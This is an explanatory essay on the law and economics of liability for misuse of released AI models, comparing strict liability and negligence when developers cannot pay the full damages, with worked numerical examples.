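# Judgment-proof AI developers and the limits of liability for misuse of released models

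## What must liability do for a developer to weigh misuse before releasing a model?

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full the damages that a court may order it to pay. Even a firm with $500 million is judgment-proof if it owes $10 billion. The idea comes from the economics of tort law, the branch of law that lets people recover their losses from whoever wrongly or dangerously caused them. It matters for artificial intelligence because developers now release models that outsiders could use to cause serious harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines a model that could carry out a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure by itself, causing thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Misuse means that someone other than the developer deliberately uses a model to harm third parties. If someone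 misused such a model, the victims might sue the developer, and economists ask whether the prospect of that suit changes what the developer does before release.

Without liability, a developer has little reason to weigh misuse before releasing a model. Suppose a developer releases a model and gains fees or standing from it. Most users have harmless or useful purposes, but one uses the model to write malware, and a hospital that has never dealt with the developer loses its records. Neither the developer nor the attacker pays for that loss in their dealings with each other. Economists call such a cost an externality, and say that a party internalizes the cost when it has to bear it and so takes it into account.

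For some products, the market can give sellers a reason to take care even without legal liability. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives the example of a product, such as a water heater, that costs 10 to make and is dangerous to its buyer if made carelessly. The careless version sells for 10 but brings expected accident losses of 9, so an informed buyer counts its full price as 19. Care adds 2 to the cost and cuts the expected losses to 3, for a full price of 15. Buyers who understand the risk therefore choose the careful firm, and the careless one loses their business.

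Victims of misuse buy nothing from the developer, so they cannot press for more care by taking their business elsewhere. Nor can they negotiate for it, because nobody knows beforehand who they will be. If somebody tried to organise everyone at risk, each person would do better to let the others pay. The developer's customers cannot be relied on to press for care on the victims' behalf. The owner of a bad water heater may flood his own basement, so he has a reason to want a safe one, but an attacker suffers nothing from the attack and may have chosen the model for its dangerous capability.

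### Strict liability and negligence

Tort liability can make an injurer pay for harm after it has happened. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care, the level of care the law requires. Negligence is the dominant rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives.

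According to Ramakrishnan, negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States today. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a service or a product, which would be subject to the partly strict rules of products liability. Many legal scholars nonetheless want strict liability for AI, so negligence and strict liability are both realistic options.

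A victim who sues for negligence must prove that duty, breach, causation and damage are each more likely than not. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) applies this test to the people who build AI systems. Misuse makes most of these elements harder to prove.

Modern courts define the duty of care broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. But they ordinarily recognise no duty to stop third parties from doing harm, with some exceptions, such as when the defendant actively increased the danger. A victim's lawyer would presumably argue that a developer did this by releasing a dangerous model. Some people in the industry appear to think that developers should owe nothing for misuse. Ramakrishnan calls that position indefensible, though he expects that courts will have to limit the duty in many contexts.

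Breach is a failure to take reasonable care. The standard is objective. As Choi explains, a developer is not excused because it did not know about a commonly used technique, or because it followed industry practice when the whole industry lags. But it does not have to adopt cutting-edge research that few others have tried.

Judge Learned Hand expressed the comparison behind this element as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, a 1947 case about a barge. He wrote that a party is negligent if it omitted a precaution whose burden, B, was less than the probability of the loss, P, multiplied by its size, L. If a precaution removes only part of a risk, its burden should be compared with the part it removes. Shavell doubts that courts calculate this explicitly. They weigh risk against the difficulty of reducing it, usually by an intuitive sense of fairness, but they demand more care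 when harm is more likely or larger and when precautions are easy, roughly as the formula would require.

Causation requires that the harm would not have occurred but for the developer's conduct, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. A third party's act, such as a criminal's misuse of the model, can break that link. But Choi points out that courts have sometimes treated hijackers as foreseeable, so a malicious prompt does not necessarily rule out the developer's liability. The developer has a stronger defence if someone else retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently.

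The last element, damage, means a concrete injury, typically to a person or to property. Courts often dismiss claims for purely economic loss, such as lost profits. A cyberattack can cause large losses of this kind, so the damages awarded may be less than the harm even when the victims win.

### Care, activity level and the form of release

A developer's care is what it spends to make misuse of a given release less likely or less harmful, such as by testing the model for dangerous abilities, training it to refuse certain requests, and protecting it from theft. Its activity level is whether, how often and how widely it releases models. A developer could take great care with every release and still release too often or too widely. Shavell makes the same distinction for drivers, whose care includes slowing down for curves and whose activity level is the number of miles they drive.

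The precautions a developer can take depend on how it releases the model. With hosted access, the model stays on computers that the developer controls, and users reach it through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for suspicious requests, check who its users are, block their access and correct the model. Ramakrishnan notes that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, so these safeguards are imperfect, but they continue to work after release. With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. Independent researchers can then study the model's inner workings in ways that hosted access seldom permits. But anyone with modest skill can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Intermediate arrangements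 give trusted parties fuller access than the public.

### The benchmark

How much care would society want? Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability that the release leads to a harmful misuse that would not otherwise have happened, and L the size of the harm. More care means a lower p(x). The release then costs society

x + p(x)L,

the care plus the expected harm. The best level of care, x\*, makes this sum as small as possible. The release itself is worth making only if its total benefit, to the developer and to everyone else, exceeds that minimum. (Benefit here is net of the ordinary costs of building and running the model.)

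An invented example gives the formula some content. All sums are in millions of dollars, and none of them is an estimate for a real model. A developer plans one release. If someone misuses the model, the harm is L = 10,000, or $10 billion. The probability of this is

p(x) = 0.02·exp(−x/50).

If the developer takes no care, the probability of harm is 2% and the expected harm is 200. Every 34.7 spent on care halves the probability. The first halving reduces expected harm by 100 and the second by 50, so both are worth the cost. A third would reduce it by only 25, which is less than the 34.7 it would cost.

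Total social cost is x + 200·exp(−x/50), and its slope is 1 − 4·exp(−x/50). Total cost is lowest where the slope is zero, which happens when exp(x/50) = 4, so x\* = 50·ln 4, or about 69.3. At that point the probability of harm is 0.5%, the expected harm is 50 and the total cost is 119.3.

| Care, x | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Total social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 200.0 | 200.0 |
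| 25 | 1.21% | 121.3 | 146.3 |
| 50 | 0.74% | 73.6 | 123.6 |
| **69.3** | **0.50%** | **50.0** | **119.3** |
| 100 | 0.27% | 27.1 | 127.1 |
| 150 | 0.10% | 10.0 | 160.0 |

The best level of care, $69.3 million, leaves a one-in-two-hundred chance of a $10 billion loss. Spending $150 million instead would cost another $80.7 million and reduce expected harm by only $40 million. A developer that stopped at $50 million would save $19.3 million but leave others to bear an extra $23.6 million of expected harm, so a court using Hand's formula should find it negligent.

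The example makes three important simplifications. It assumes a single size of harm, though real misuse ranges from petty fraud to catastrophe. It treats the developer as risk-neutral, so that a 1% chance of paying 100 weighs the same as paying 1 for certain. It also ignores precautions that potential victims can take, such as patching their software. Shavell shows that full compensation can weaken victims' incentive to take precautions, and that the law can address this by denying damages to careless victims.

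### When strict liability meets the benchmark

Suppose the developer is strictly liable and pays for all the harm. It spends x on care and expects to pay p(x)L in damages, so its own expected cost is x + p(x)L, the same sum that society wants to minimize. It spends 69.3 on care because that minimizes its cost. Its total expected cost from releasing the model is then 119.3, so it will release only if doing so is worth more than that to it.

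A negligence rule can also lead a developer to take the same care. If courts set due care at 69.3, a developer that spends 69.3 owes nothing when harm occurs. One that spends less is liable for all the harm, and its expected total cost is at least 119.3, so it does better to comply. But negligence affects the decision to release differently, because a compliant developer never pays for the harm that remains.

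Courts also need less information under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, Shavell observes, a court has to establish only the harm. Under negligence, it must also determine what the injurer did and what it should have done, and the standard tends to leave out precautions the court cannot observe. A court could probably establish whether a developer ran a well-known safety test, but it would have much more trouble establishing how hard the developer's staff tried to break the model. A developer liable only for negligence therefore has less reason to spend money on those attempts.

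So strict liability looks like the better instrument in theory. It reproduces the benchmark if the developer pays all of L, courts always attribute harm caused by its model to the developer, and the developer can both act on the risk and capture the benefits of release.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for misuse is that the developer would bear all the costs of a release but capture only some of the benefits. General-purpose models are likely to have large spillover benefits, which are gains to people who do not pay the developer for them. Suppose a release is worth 80 to the developer and 100 to others, and costs 119.3. The total benefit of 180 exceeds the cost, so the release is good for society, but a strictly liable developer would compare only its own 80 with the 119.3 and decline to release.

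In a later article that Ramakrishnan quotes, Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and subsidising the spillover. A subsidy of 100 would make the release in the example worthwhile for the developer. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change decisions about particular capabilities. If a developer must pay whenever someone uses a piece of code maliciously, it will make the model refuse requests for such code even when nearly everyone who asks is honest. Only a subsidy for answering those requests would change that, and he doubts that any legislature will enact one. This seems right, but the argument depends on how large the spillovers are. If the developer's own gain exceeds 119.3, strict liability does not block the release, whatever others stand to gain. Negligence would not necessarily strike a better balance, because courts would have to judge which releases and precautions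 were reasonable, and Ramakrishnan accepts that they may judge badly.

The developer must also be able to reduce the risk. Choi warns that if developers do not know how to prevent harm at reasonable cost, strict liability only deters them and no longer pushes them to use what they know. They might release less without making their releases safer. The problem is worse for general-purpose models because people can misuse them in so many ways, and a developer that publishes its weights must take nearly all its precautions before release.

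Attribution fails when victims cannot show which model the attacker used, or that the model made any difference. A developer that expects this to happen often will discount the damages accordingly.

Finally, Shavell's basic results assume that injurers can pay for the losses they cause, which are 10,000 in the example. For simplicity, the example assumes that spending on care does not reduce the assets available for damages. A developer that owns 500 and spends 69.3 on care therefore still has 500 for its victims, one twentieth of their losses.

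## How do developers behave when the harm exceeds what they can pay?

A developer can't lose more than it owns, however much a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how this limit affects the care that injurers take. In his example, an injurer with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000.

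Call the injurer's assets y and suppose that they are smaller than the harm, L. Under strict liability, the injurer then minimizes

x + p(x)y

instead of x + p(x)L. It behaves as though the harm were y, even if it knows perfectly well that the harm is L. Shavell assumes that care makes harm less likely without making it smaller. He also assumes that care takes effort instead of money, so that it leaves y unchanged, and that the injurer has no liability insurance.

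### Strict liability with limited assets

Shavell proves (Proposition 1) that an injurer under strict liability takes no care if its assets are low enough, and that above that point its care rises with its assets. In the example from the previous section, the first dollar that a developer with assets of y million dollars spends on care reduces the damages it expects to pay by y/2,500 dollars. A developer with $500 million would save 20 cents by spending that dollar, and less with each further dollar, so it spends nothing. The same is true of every developer with $2.5 billion or less. The probability of harm stays at 2% and the expected harm at $200 million.

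If the developer's assets y exceed 2,500, its best choice is to spend x = 50·ln(y/2,500) on care. With assets of 5,000, it spends 34.7, which halves the probability of harm to 1%. It then expects to pay 50 (1% of 5,000), but the expected harm is 100. Spending another 34.7 would reduce the expected harm by 50 but save the developer only 25, so it doesn't spend more.

### Why negligence can do better

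Under negligence, a developer that takes due care, again set at 69.3, owes nothing. It therefore takes due care if being negligent would cost more in care and expected damages combined. If a developer that owns 5,000 were negligent, it would minimize its costs by spending 34.7 on care, as it would under strict liability, and would expect to pay 50 in damages. The total of 84.7 is more than 69.3, so it takes due care. A negligent developer that owns 3,000 would spend 9.1 on care and expect to pay 50 in damages. That total is only 59.1, so it prefers to be negligent.

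When a developer's assets reach about 3,679, its care jumps from 19.3 to 69.3, and expected harm falls from 135.9 to 50.

| Developer's assets | Care under strict liability | Expected harm under strict liability | Care under negligence | Expected harm under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 200.0 | 0 | 200.0 |
| 2,500 | 0 | 200.0 | 0 | 200.0 |
| 3,000 | 9.1 | 166.7 | 9.1 | 166.7 |
| 4,000 | 23.5 | 125.0 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
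| 5,000 | 34.7 | 100.0 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| 7,500 | 54.9 | 66.7 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 69.3 | 50.0 | 69.3 | 50.0 |

The jump happens because taking due care ends liability altogether under negligence, while under strict liability more care only makes liability less likely. If the developer with 5,000 raises its care from 34.7 to 69.3, it spends another 34.7. Its expected damages fall by only 25 under strict liability, which is too little to justify the spending, but by the full 50 under negligence.

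Shavell also proves that the asset level at which a developer switches from negligence to compliance is always below L. For a developer with assets of exactly L, negligence would cost at least x\* + p(x\*)L, while compliance would cost only x\*. Compliance is therefore strictly cheaper for that developer, and also for a slightly poorer one. As assets fall further, negligence gets cheaper and compliance costs the same, so eventually the developer stops complying.

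J. S. Summers's 1983 article, *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, made the same point about negligence for risk-neutral injurers who cannot buy insurance. Shavell credits Summers and says he wrote the first version of his own article before Summers's appeared.

Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, show how to calculate the assets at which an injurer begins to comply. They divide the injurer's saving at each level of care below the standard by the probability of harm at that level, and the largest result is the cut-off. In the example, the largest result comes from spending 19.3 on care, which saves the developer 50 and leaves a 1.36% risk of harm. That saving is worth the risk unless the developer has at least 3,679 to lose, which is 10,000 divided by e, or about 37% of the harm. The percentage depends on the exponential curve used in the example.

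Whether developers comply also depends on where courts set the standard of care. If courts demanded care of 100 instead of 69.3, developers would need assets of about 6,796 before they complied, and those that did comply would spend too much on care. Stremitzer and Tabbach think courts may well set the standard too high, partly because of hindsight bias. This seems especially likely after a $10 billion attack, when almost any precaution the developer left out will look cheap.

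*Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2003) shows that a court can get an injurer with few assets to take more care by lowering the standard of care. The developer with 3,000 ignores a standard of 69.3 and spends 9.1. It would comply with a standard of 59, and expected harm would fall from 166.7 to about 61. But a developer with 500 would comply only with a standard of 10 or less, and even a standard of 10 would leave expected harm at 164. The court would also have to know the developer's assets, and a developer could get a lower standard by keeping its assets small.

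### Should a negligent developer pay for all the harm?

Under the rule described so far, a negligent developer pays for any harm that follows, including harm that due care would not have prevented. The legal scholars Mark Grady, in 1983, and Marcel Kahan, in 1989, objected that this ignores the requirement that the negligence cause the harm. Stremitzer and Tabbach retell Kahan's example of a cricket ground whose owner built a 9-foot fence when due care required a 10-foot one. The owner is liable if a ball crosses at nine and a half feet and hurts someone, but not if it crosses at 11 feet, because the proper fence would not have stopped it either.

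This removes the jump. A developer that spends 34.7 on care instead of 69.3 raises the probability of harm from 0.5% to 1%, so half of the expected harm would have happened even with due care. If the developer owns 5,000, its expected damages are now 25 instead of 50. Its total cost is 59.7, less than the 69.3 it would spend to comply, so it stays negligent.

The same thing happens at every level of assets below 10,000. A negligent developer's expected cost is now

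x + [p(x) − p(x\*)]y,

which is the cost under strict liability minus p(x\*)y. The subtracted amount does not depend on x, so the same level of care minimizes both. Put another way, a developer that falls just short of due care now owes almost nothing, so it gains almost nothing by taking the last step. Stremitzer and Tabbach prove that negligence with this limit produces exactly the care that strict liability does.

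How much this matters for misuse depends on what courts can find out afterwards. In the cricket example, the court knows how high the ball was. If a developer offers hosted access without a filter for malware requests, its records may show what the attacker typed, and a court could then work out whether the filter would have blocked it. But if the developer tested its model less thoroughly than it should have, nobody may be able to tell whether better testing would have prevented the attack.

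Stremitzer and Tabbach argue that courts often award full damages when they cannot rule out that negligence caused the harm. Some American courts, for instance, have let malpractice claims go to a jury on evidence that the doctor's negligence increased the risk. If courts treated AI developers the same way, the jump would return.

A court could instead require victims to show that negligence was more likely than not the cause of their harm. In the example, once a developer spends 34.7 on care, due care would have prevented only half of the remaining harm, so no victim could show this. Any developer with more than about 1,733 in assets would therefore spend 34.7 and stop there. A developer with 2,500 would take more care than under either basic rule, but one that could pay for all the harm would cut its care in half.

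Stremitzer and Tabbach prefer proportional liability, under which a negligent injurer always pays, but only for the share of the harm that its negligence probably caused. Courts have used something like it when victims could not tell which manufacturer's product had injured them. Under Grady and Kahan's rule, the developer that owns 5,000 and spends 34.7 owes 10,000 in half of the cases where harm occurs, and can pay only half of that. Under proportional liability, it owes 5,000 in all of those cases and can pay in full. This raises its expected payment from 25 to 50, which makes it better off complying. The jump in spending therefore returns at the same asset level, 3,679.

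The advantage of a negligence rule depends a good deal on how courts handle causation. It would survive if courts awarded either full or proportional damages when causation is uncertain, but not if they could tell exactly which attacks due care would have stopped and held negligent developers liable only for those.

### Care that costs money, and developers that dislike risk

For an AI developer, much of the cost of care is money spent on staff, computing and outside testers. Victims cannot collect money that has already been spent. T. Randolph Beard pointed out in 1990 that this in effect gives a judgment-proof injurer a discount on care. If harm occurs, the injurer would have lost a dollar it spent on care to victims anyway, so the expected cost of that dollar is only 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability of harm at care level x.

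In *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, Miceli and Segerson (2002) show that under strict liability, poor injurers still take too little care, but somewhat richer ones may take too much because they would rather spend their money preventing an accident than lose it in one. Care drops back to the best level once the injurer can pay for the harm in full. Under negligence, care still jumps to the legal standard once assets reach a certain level, which is lower than the amount needed to pay in full.

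The discount is small when harm is unlikely. Trout (2025) makes this point about rare catastrophes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, and it holds in the example. The risk there is at most 2%, so the discount is never more than two cents on the dollar. Under strict liability, it raises the care taken by a developer with assets of 5,000 from 34.7 to 34.8. No developer overspends by more than about 0.25, and the asset level at which developers begin to comply with a negligence standard rises only from 3,679 to about 3,700.

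Miceli and Segerson also consider the cost of going to court. Victims will not sue a developer whose remaining assets would barely cover the legal bills, so the poorest developers take no care. A slightly richer developer may spend money on care just to reduce its assets until nobody would bother to sue it. This could matter for a small developer but is unlikely to matter much for one facing claims in the billions.

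Shavell's Proposition 1 covers both risk-averse and risk-neutral injurers. A risk-averse developer would pay extra to avoid a chance of ruin. Under strict liability, Shavell expects such a developer to take more than the optimal level of care if its assets are about equal to the harm. Under negligence, risk aversion makes compliance more attractive because a developer that complies faces no risk of damages. A risk-averse developer would therefore begin to comply at an asset level below 3,679. Trout, however, regards firms as typically risk-neutral, in which case these effects are probably small for a company with many investors.

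### Care that limits the size of the harm

Some precautions make harm smaller instead of less likely. For example, a developer hosting a model might notice an attack and cut off the attacker's access before the damage spreads. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) shows that limited assets affect these precautions differently. Under strict liability, an injurer with limited assets takes either the best level of care or none.

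To see why, suppose instead that the probability of harm stays at 2% and care reduces the size of the harm to 10,000·exp(−x/50). Expected harm at each level of care is the same as before, so the best level is still 69.3, which would reduce the harm to 2,500.

Under strict liability, a developer with assets of 5,000 takes no care, even though it could pay in full for the harm of 2,500 that would remain at the best level of care. That level would cost it 69.3 plus an expected liability of 50 (2% of 2,500), or 119.3 in total. With no care, it expects to lose 100 (2% of 5,000). Moderate care would not help it, because it still loses all its assets if the harm is at least 5,000. In the original example, this developer spent 34.7 on care. Here, a strictly liable developer spends nothing until its assets reach about 5,966.

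Under a negligence rule, the same developer pays 69.3 if it complies and expects to lose 100 if it takes no care, so it complies. A developer will comply if its assets are at least about 3,466.

Grady and Kahan's objection does not change the result here. Had the developer taken due care, the harm would still have been 2,500, so a careless developer owes 7,500 instead of 10,000, which is still more than it has. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan show that negligence keeps its advantage over strict liability whenever care reduces only the size of the harm, whether or not courts subtract the harm that would have happened anyway.

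### Negligence for foundation models

Ramakrishnan uses the theory to argue for negligence over strict liability for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's leading AI systems. Misuse of these models, he writes, could cause so much harm that paying for it would bankrupt even the richest developers. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage. The other is considerably more profitable but carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care.

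This example is about the size of the harm, so Grady and Kahan's objection does not defeat it. But the incentive is limited, because a developer with $500 billion has an expected loss of only 1% of that, or $5 billion. If the riskier release would earn it $6 billion more, it will choose that release under a negligence rule too.

Ramakrishnan also gives an example in which care reduces the probability of harm. A developer has assets of $5 billion and might cause $200 billion in damages. Without precautions the risk is 2%. It can choose among these safety regimes:

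| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | True expected harm | Developer's expected loss if liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic regime, at a total expected cost of $60 million. Ramakrishnan says a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced and comprehensive regimes, depending on how closely the court's standard of reasonable care matches the reductions in risk.

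I think his own figures show that this is too optimistic about the comprehensive regime.

Hand's formula calls for the regime above the advanced one, since moving up costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. But that regime costs $200 million in total, while the basic regime costs a developer with $5 billion only $60 million, even if every jury would find it negligent. The developer would therefore reject the stricter regime even if adopting it guaranteed escape from liability. It would adopt the advanced regime, but only if it expected juries to accept that regime as reasonable more than 60% of the time. So negligence improves on strict liability here only if courts accept less care than the formula requires, much as Ganuza and Gomez would predict.

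Ramakrishnan does not address Grady and Kahan's objection when he discusses insolvency. The objection would further weaken this second example, because a developer under the basic regime would have to pay only for harm that better precautions would have prevented.

Ramakrishnan has another argument that depends less on exact figures. Under negligence, a company's general counsel can tell its leaders that following best practice on testing and safeguards will give them some protection from ruinous damages. Ramakrishnan thinks that the lawyers would have no such argument under strict liability, and that decisions would fall to businesspeople and programmers who may be less sensitive to the risk. He overstates the problem when a precaution makes harm less likely, because the lawyers could then argue that it also makes ruin less likely. But their case would be stronger under negligence, where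 taking the precaution might also help the company win the lawsuit if harm occurred.

Ramakrishnan concedes that real defendants may be less rational than the theory assumes. But he argues that the assumption fits sophisticated companies better than it fits anyone else, and that with so much at stake, even an imperfectly rational company should respond to liability.

### What else a developer stands to lose

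All these calculations assume that the developer weighs only the cost of care against the damages it can pay. Trout, who works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, objects that the theory of judgment-proof injurers leaves out a firm's wish to survive, its competition with other firms and the psychology of its leaders.

A firm that goes bankrupt loses its future profits and its present assets. Some of those profits are already part of y, because victims could sell the business or take it over. But the staff might leave, and the founders would lose control of a company they had spent years building. The founders would want to avoid that loss even though victims could not collect it. Suppose a developer has 5,000 in assets and its owners would lose another 2,500 in this way. Under strict liability, they would act as if they had 7,500 at stake and spend 54.9 on care instead of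 34.7, although their victims could still collect only 5,000.

Concern for reputation can have a similar effect. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies that found the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the damages do. He thinks negligence has an advantage here too, because plaintiffs who must prove fault have more reason to uncover and publicise what the company did wrong.

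Competition and overconfidence reduce care. Trout says the leading AI companies see their race for market share as existential, and a company that expects to fail if it falls behind has less to lose by taking a risk. He also expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Under strict liability, a developer that believes the risk is half its true size will take the same care as one with half the assets. Even with assets of 10,000, enough to pay for all the harm, it would spend only 34.7 on care.

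## Does liability control whether and how widely a model is released, as well as how carefully?

In the example so far, the developer always releases its model and chooses only how much to spend on care. But liability may also change the developer's activity level, meaning whether it releases a model at all, how capable that model is, how many users it reaches, and whether the developer hosts it or publishes the weights. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) showed that the two rules affect activity differently even when they lead to the same level of care.

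Under a negligence rule, a driver who takes due care owes nothing if he hits a pedestrian. He therefore decides how far to drive by considering only what the trip is worth to him, and he may go out on a whim even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at risk. A strictly liable driver pays for every accident he causes, so he takes a trip only if it is worth more to him than the burden of taking care plus the damages he expects to pay.

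Strict liability limits how much a business sells by raising its prices. Under negligence, careful taxi drivers don't pay for the accidents they cause, so competition keeps fares too low and people take too many rides. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected accident losses and people take fewer rides. A developer that sells hosted access to its model could also raise its price to cover its liability. But a developer that gives its model's weights away has no price to raise, so liability can limit the model's use only by changing the developer's decision to publish.

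The formal version, in roughly the notation of Shavell's 2005 survey, uses z for the level of activity and b(z) for what the activity is worth to the injurer. Each unit of activity requires care of x and causes expected harm of p(x)L. Society wants to maximize

b(z) − z[x + p(x)L],

and so does a strictly liable injurer that can pay in full. It expands until one more unit would bring it a benefit of only x\* + p(x\*)L. A careful injurer under negligence maximizes b(z) − zx\* instead, so it goes on until one more unit would bring it only x\*. The difference between these stopping points is p(x\*)L, the harm that remains despite due care.

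In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell noted that excessive activity is a minor problem if due care prevents most of the harm. In his example, due care reduces expected harm from 200 to 50, so a quarter of it remains.

Suppose a developer that already takes due care could open its model to another group of users. This would earn it $3 million and raise the probability of the $10 billion harm by 0.05 percentage points, which adds $5 million to expected harm. Under negligence, the developer would admit the new users because it isn't liable for harm when it has taken due care. Under strict liability, a developer that could pay in full would refuse, because its expected liability would rise by more than it earned. If it had only $5 billion in assets, its expected liability would rise by just $2.5 million, so it would admit them.

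Nor would that developer have a reason to leave out a capability that doubled the size of the harm, as Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar example showed.

### A release worth 100 to the developer

Now suppose a release is worth 100 to the developer and nothing to anyone else. Even with the best level of care, it costs society 119.3, so society would lose 19.3 and the release should not go ahead.

Under strict liability, a developer that can pay in full expects to bear the whole cost of 119.3, which exceeds the benefit of 100, so it doesn't release the model. A developer with assets of 5,000 bears only 84.7 (34.7 in care and 50 in expected damages), so it releases the model and expects a net gain of 15.3. Because it takes too little care, the release costs society 134.7, for a net loss of 34.7.

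Under negligence, both developers would spend 69.3 on due care and owe nothing. They would both release, and society would lose 19.3 each time.

Strict liability therefore gives a better result than negligence for the solvent developer but a worse one for the developer with 5,000 in assets. Strict liability prevents this release only if the developer has assets of at least about 6,796, or roughly two-thirds of the harm. A developer with assets between 3,679 and 6,796 would release under either rule but take more care under negligence. Below 3,679, a developer would ignore the standard of care, so the two rules have the same effect.

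### Can a court find the release itself negligent?

Courts seldom ask whether the defendant should have engaged in an activity at all, though negligence would control activity better if they did. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, describes such claims as uncommon. Shavell suggests that courts lack the information they would need to work out how much of the activity was desirable, which depends on how much the injurer valued it. Ramakrishnan imagines a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians for little benefit, but few judges would let a jury hold the driver liable for choosing that route.

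Gabriel Weil, a law professor who works on AI governance, thinks this makes negligence a poor fit for frontier AI. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, he argues that courts look for a precaution the developer should have taken, but some harms come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent." If no reasonable precaution would have helped, Weil says, a court has no basis for finding the developer negligent.

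Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan also looked at how AI developers have answered complaints about dangerous model behavior. They all said they had taken reasonable precautions, and he found none that called the behavior impossible to predict or prevent.

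This answer works well for models that malfunction, but less well for misuse. A general-purpose model that helps millions of people and one attacker is more like a car or a gun than a drug that nobody should take. Ramakrishnan himself notes that judges often stop claims against sellers of cars and guns before a jury hears them. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid licenses. He approves of such rulings because they protect useful products, but they also reduce the pressure that negligence liability puts on the decision to release.

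Ruling that a release was negligent in itself can also leave society worse off if the developer is judgment-proof. Suppose a court correctly rules this way on the release worth 100. The developer then owes damages however careful it was, as it would under strict liability. A solvent developer would decline to release. A developer with assets of 5,000 would release anyway, and would cut its care from 69.3 to 34.7 because due care no longer protects it from liability. The ruling would increase society's loss from 19.3 to 34.7.

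Courts could also restrain activity indirectly by demanding more care. Shavell shows that if courts can't control activity, they should generally set due care above the otherwise optimal level. The extra care reduces the harm and makes the activity less attractive. In the example, a standard slightly above 100 would stop a solvent developer from making the release worth 100. But a solvent developer with a release worth 200 would comply, raising the total social cost of that release from 119.3 to about 127.1. A developer with 5,000 in assets would ignore the standard, since being negligent would cost it only 84.7.

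### Benefits that the developer does not capture

Now suppose the release is still worth 100 to the developer but also brings spillover benefits of 40 to other people. The total benefit of 140 exceeds the cost of 119.3, so the release is worth making. A solvent developer would still decline under strict liability, because its own benefit of 100 is less than 119.3, but it would go ahead under negligence.

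| Developer and rule | Cost the developer expects to bear | Does it release? | Net social gain without spillovers | Net social gain with spillovers of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets of 10,000, strict liability | 119.3 | No | 0 | 0 |
| Assets of 5,000, strict liability | 84.7 | Yes | −34.7 | 5.3 |
| Assets of 5,000 or 10,000, negligence | 69.3 | Yes | −19.3 | 20.7 |
| Assets of 500, either rule | 10.0 | Yes | −100.0 | −60.0 |

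When a release has spillover benefits, limited assets can accidentally improve the decision to release. The strictly liable developer with 5,000 in assets makes a worthwhile release that a richer developer would refuse, though it takes too little care. But a developer with 500 makes the same release with no care, and society loses 60.

Spillovers can arise even when users pay. In Shavell's example, a railroad that begins to serve a town may earn less than the residents gain, because it doesn't know what each trip is worth to each passenger and can't charge accordingly. A developer that charges everyone the same subscription is in a similar position. One that publishes its weights for free collects nothing directly from its users, so almost all the benefit may go to others.

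Ramakrishnan adds that open weights help independent researchers and may reduce the risks to privacy and competition that would arise if a few companies controlled every model. Models that can find security flaws may also help defenders more than attackers. He cites the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which has said that security experts generally believe this about open security tools, but he calls the effect of AI models an open empirical question.

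Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 article by the legal scholar Keith Hylton for his objection that strict liability ignores such benefits. As an example, he imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into someone's crypto wallet. He also imagines a model that makes it so easy to send email that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay in both cases, but he thinks virtually every court would refuse to hold the developer liable.

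One traditional reply is that an activity should stop if it can't pay for the damage it does. An English court took this view in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), a case about a dangerous machine. This reasoning holds only if the owner receives all the benefits. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some useful vaccines off the market.

He adds that liability affects which markets a developer enters. Many people who use consumer chatbots have mental-health problems, so a developer may face more claims from consumers than from companies buying equally profitable services. It would then have a reason to favor companies even if consumers would benefit more. A negligence rule would reduce this distortion but not remove it, because developers would still fear mistaken verdicts and legal costs.

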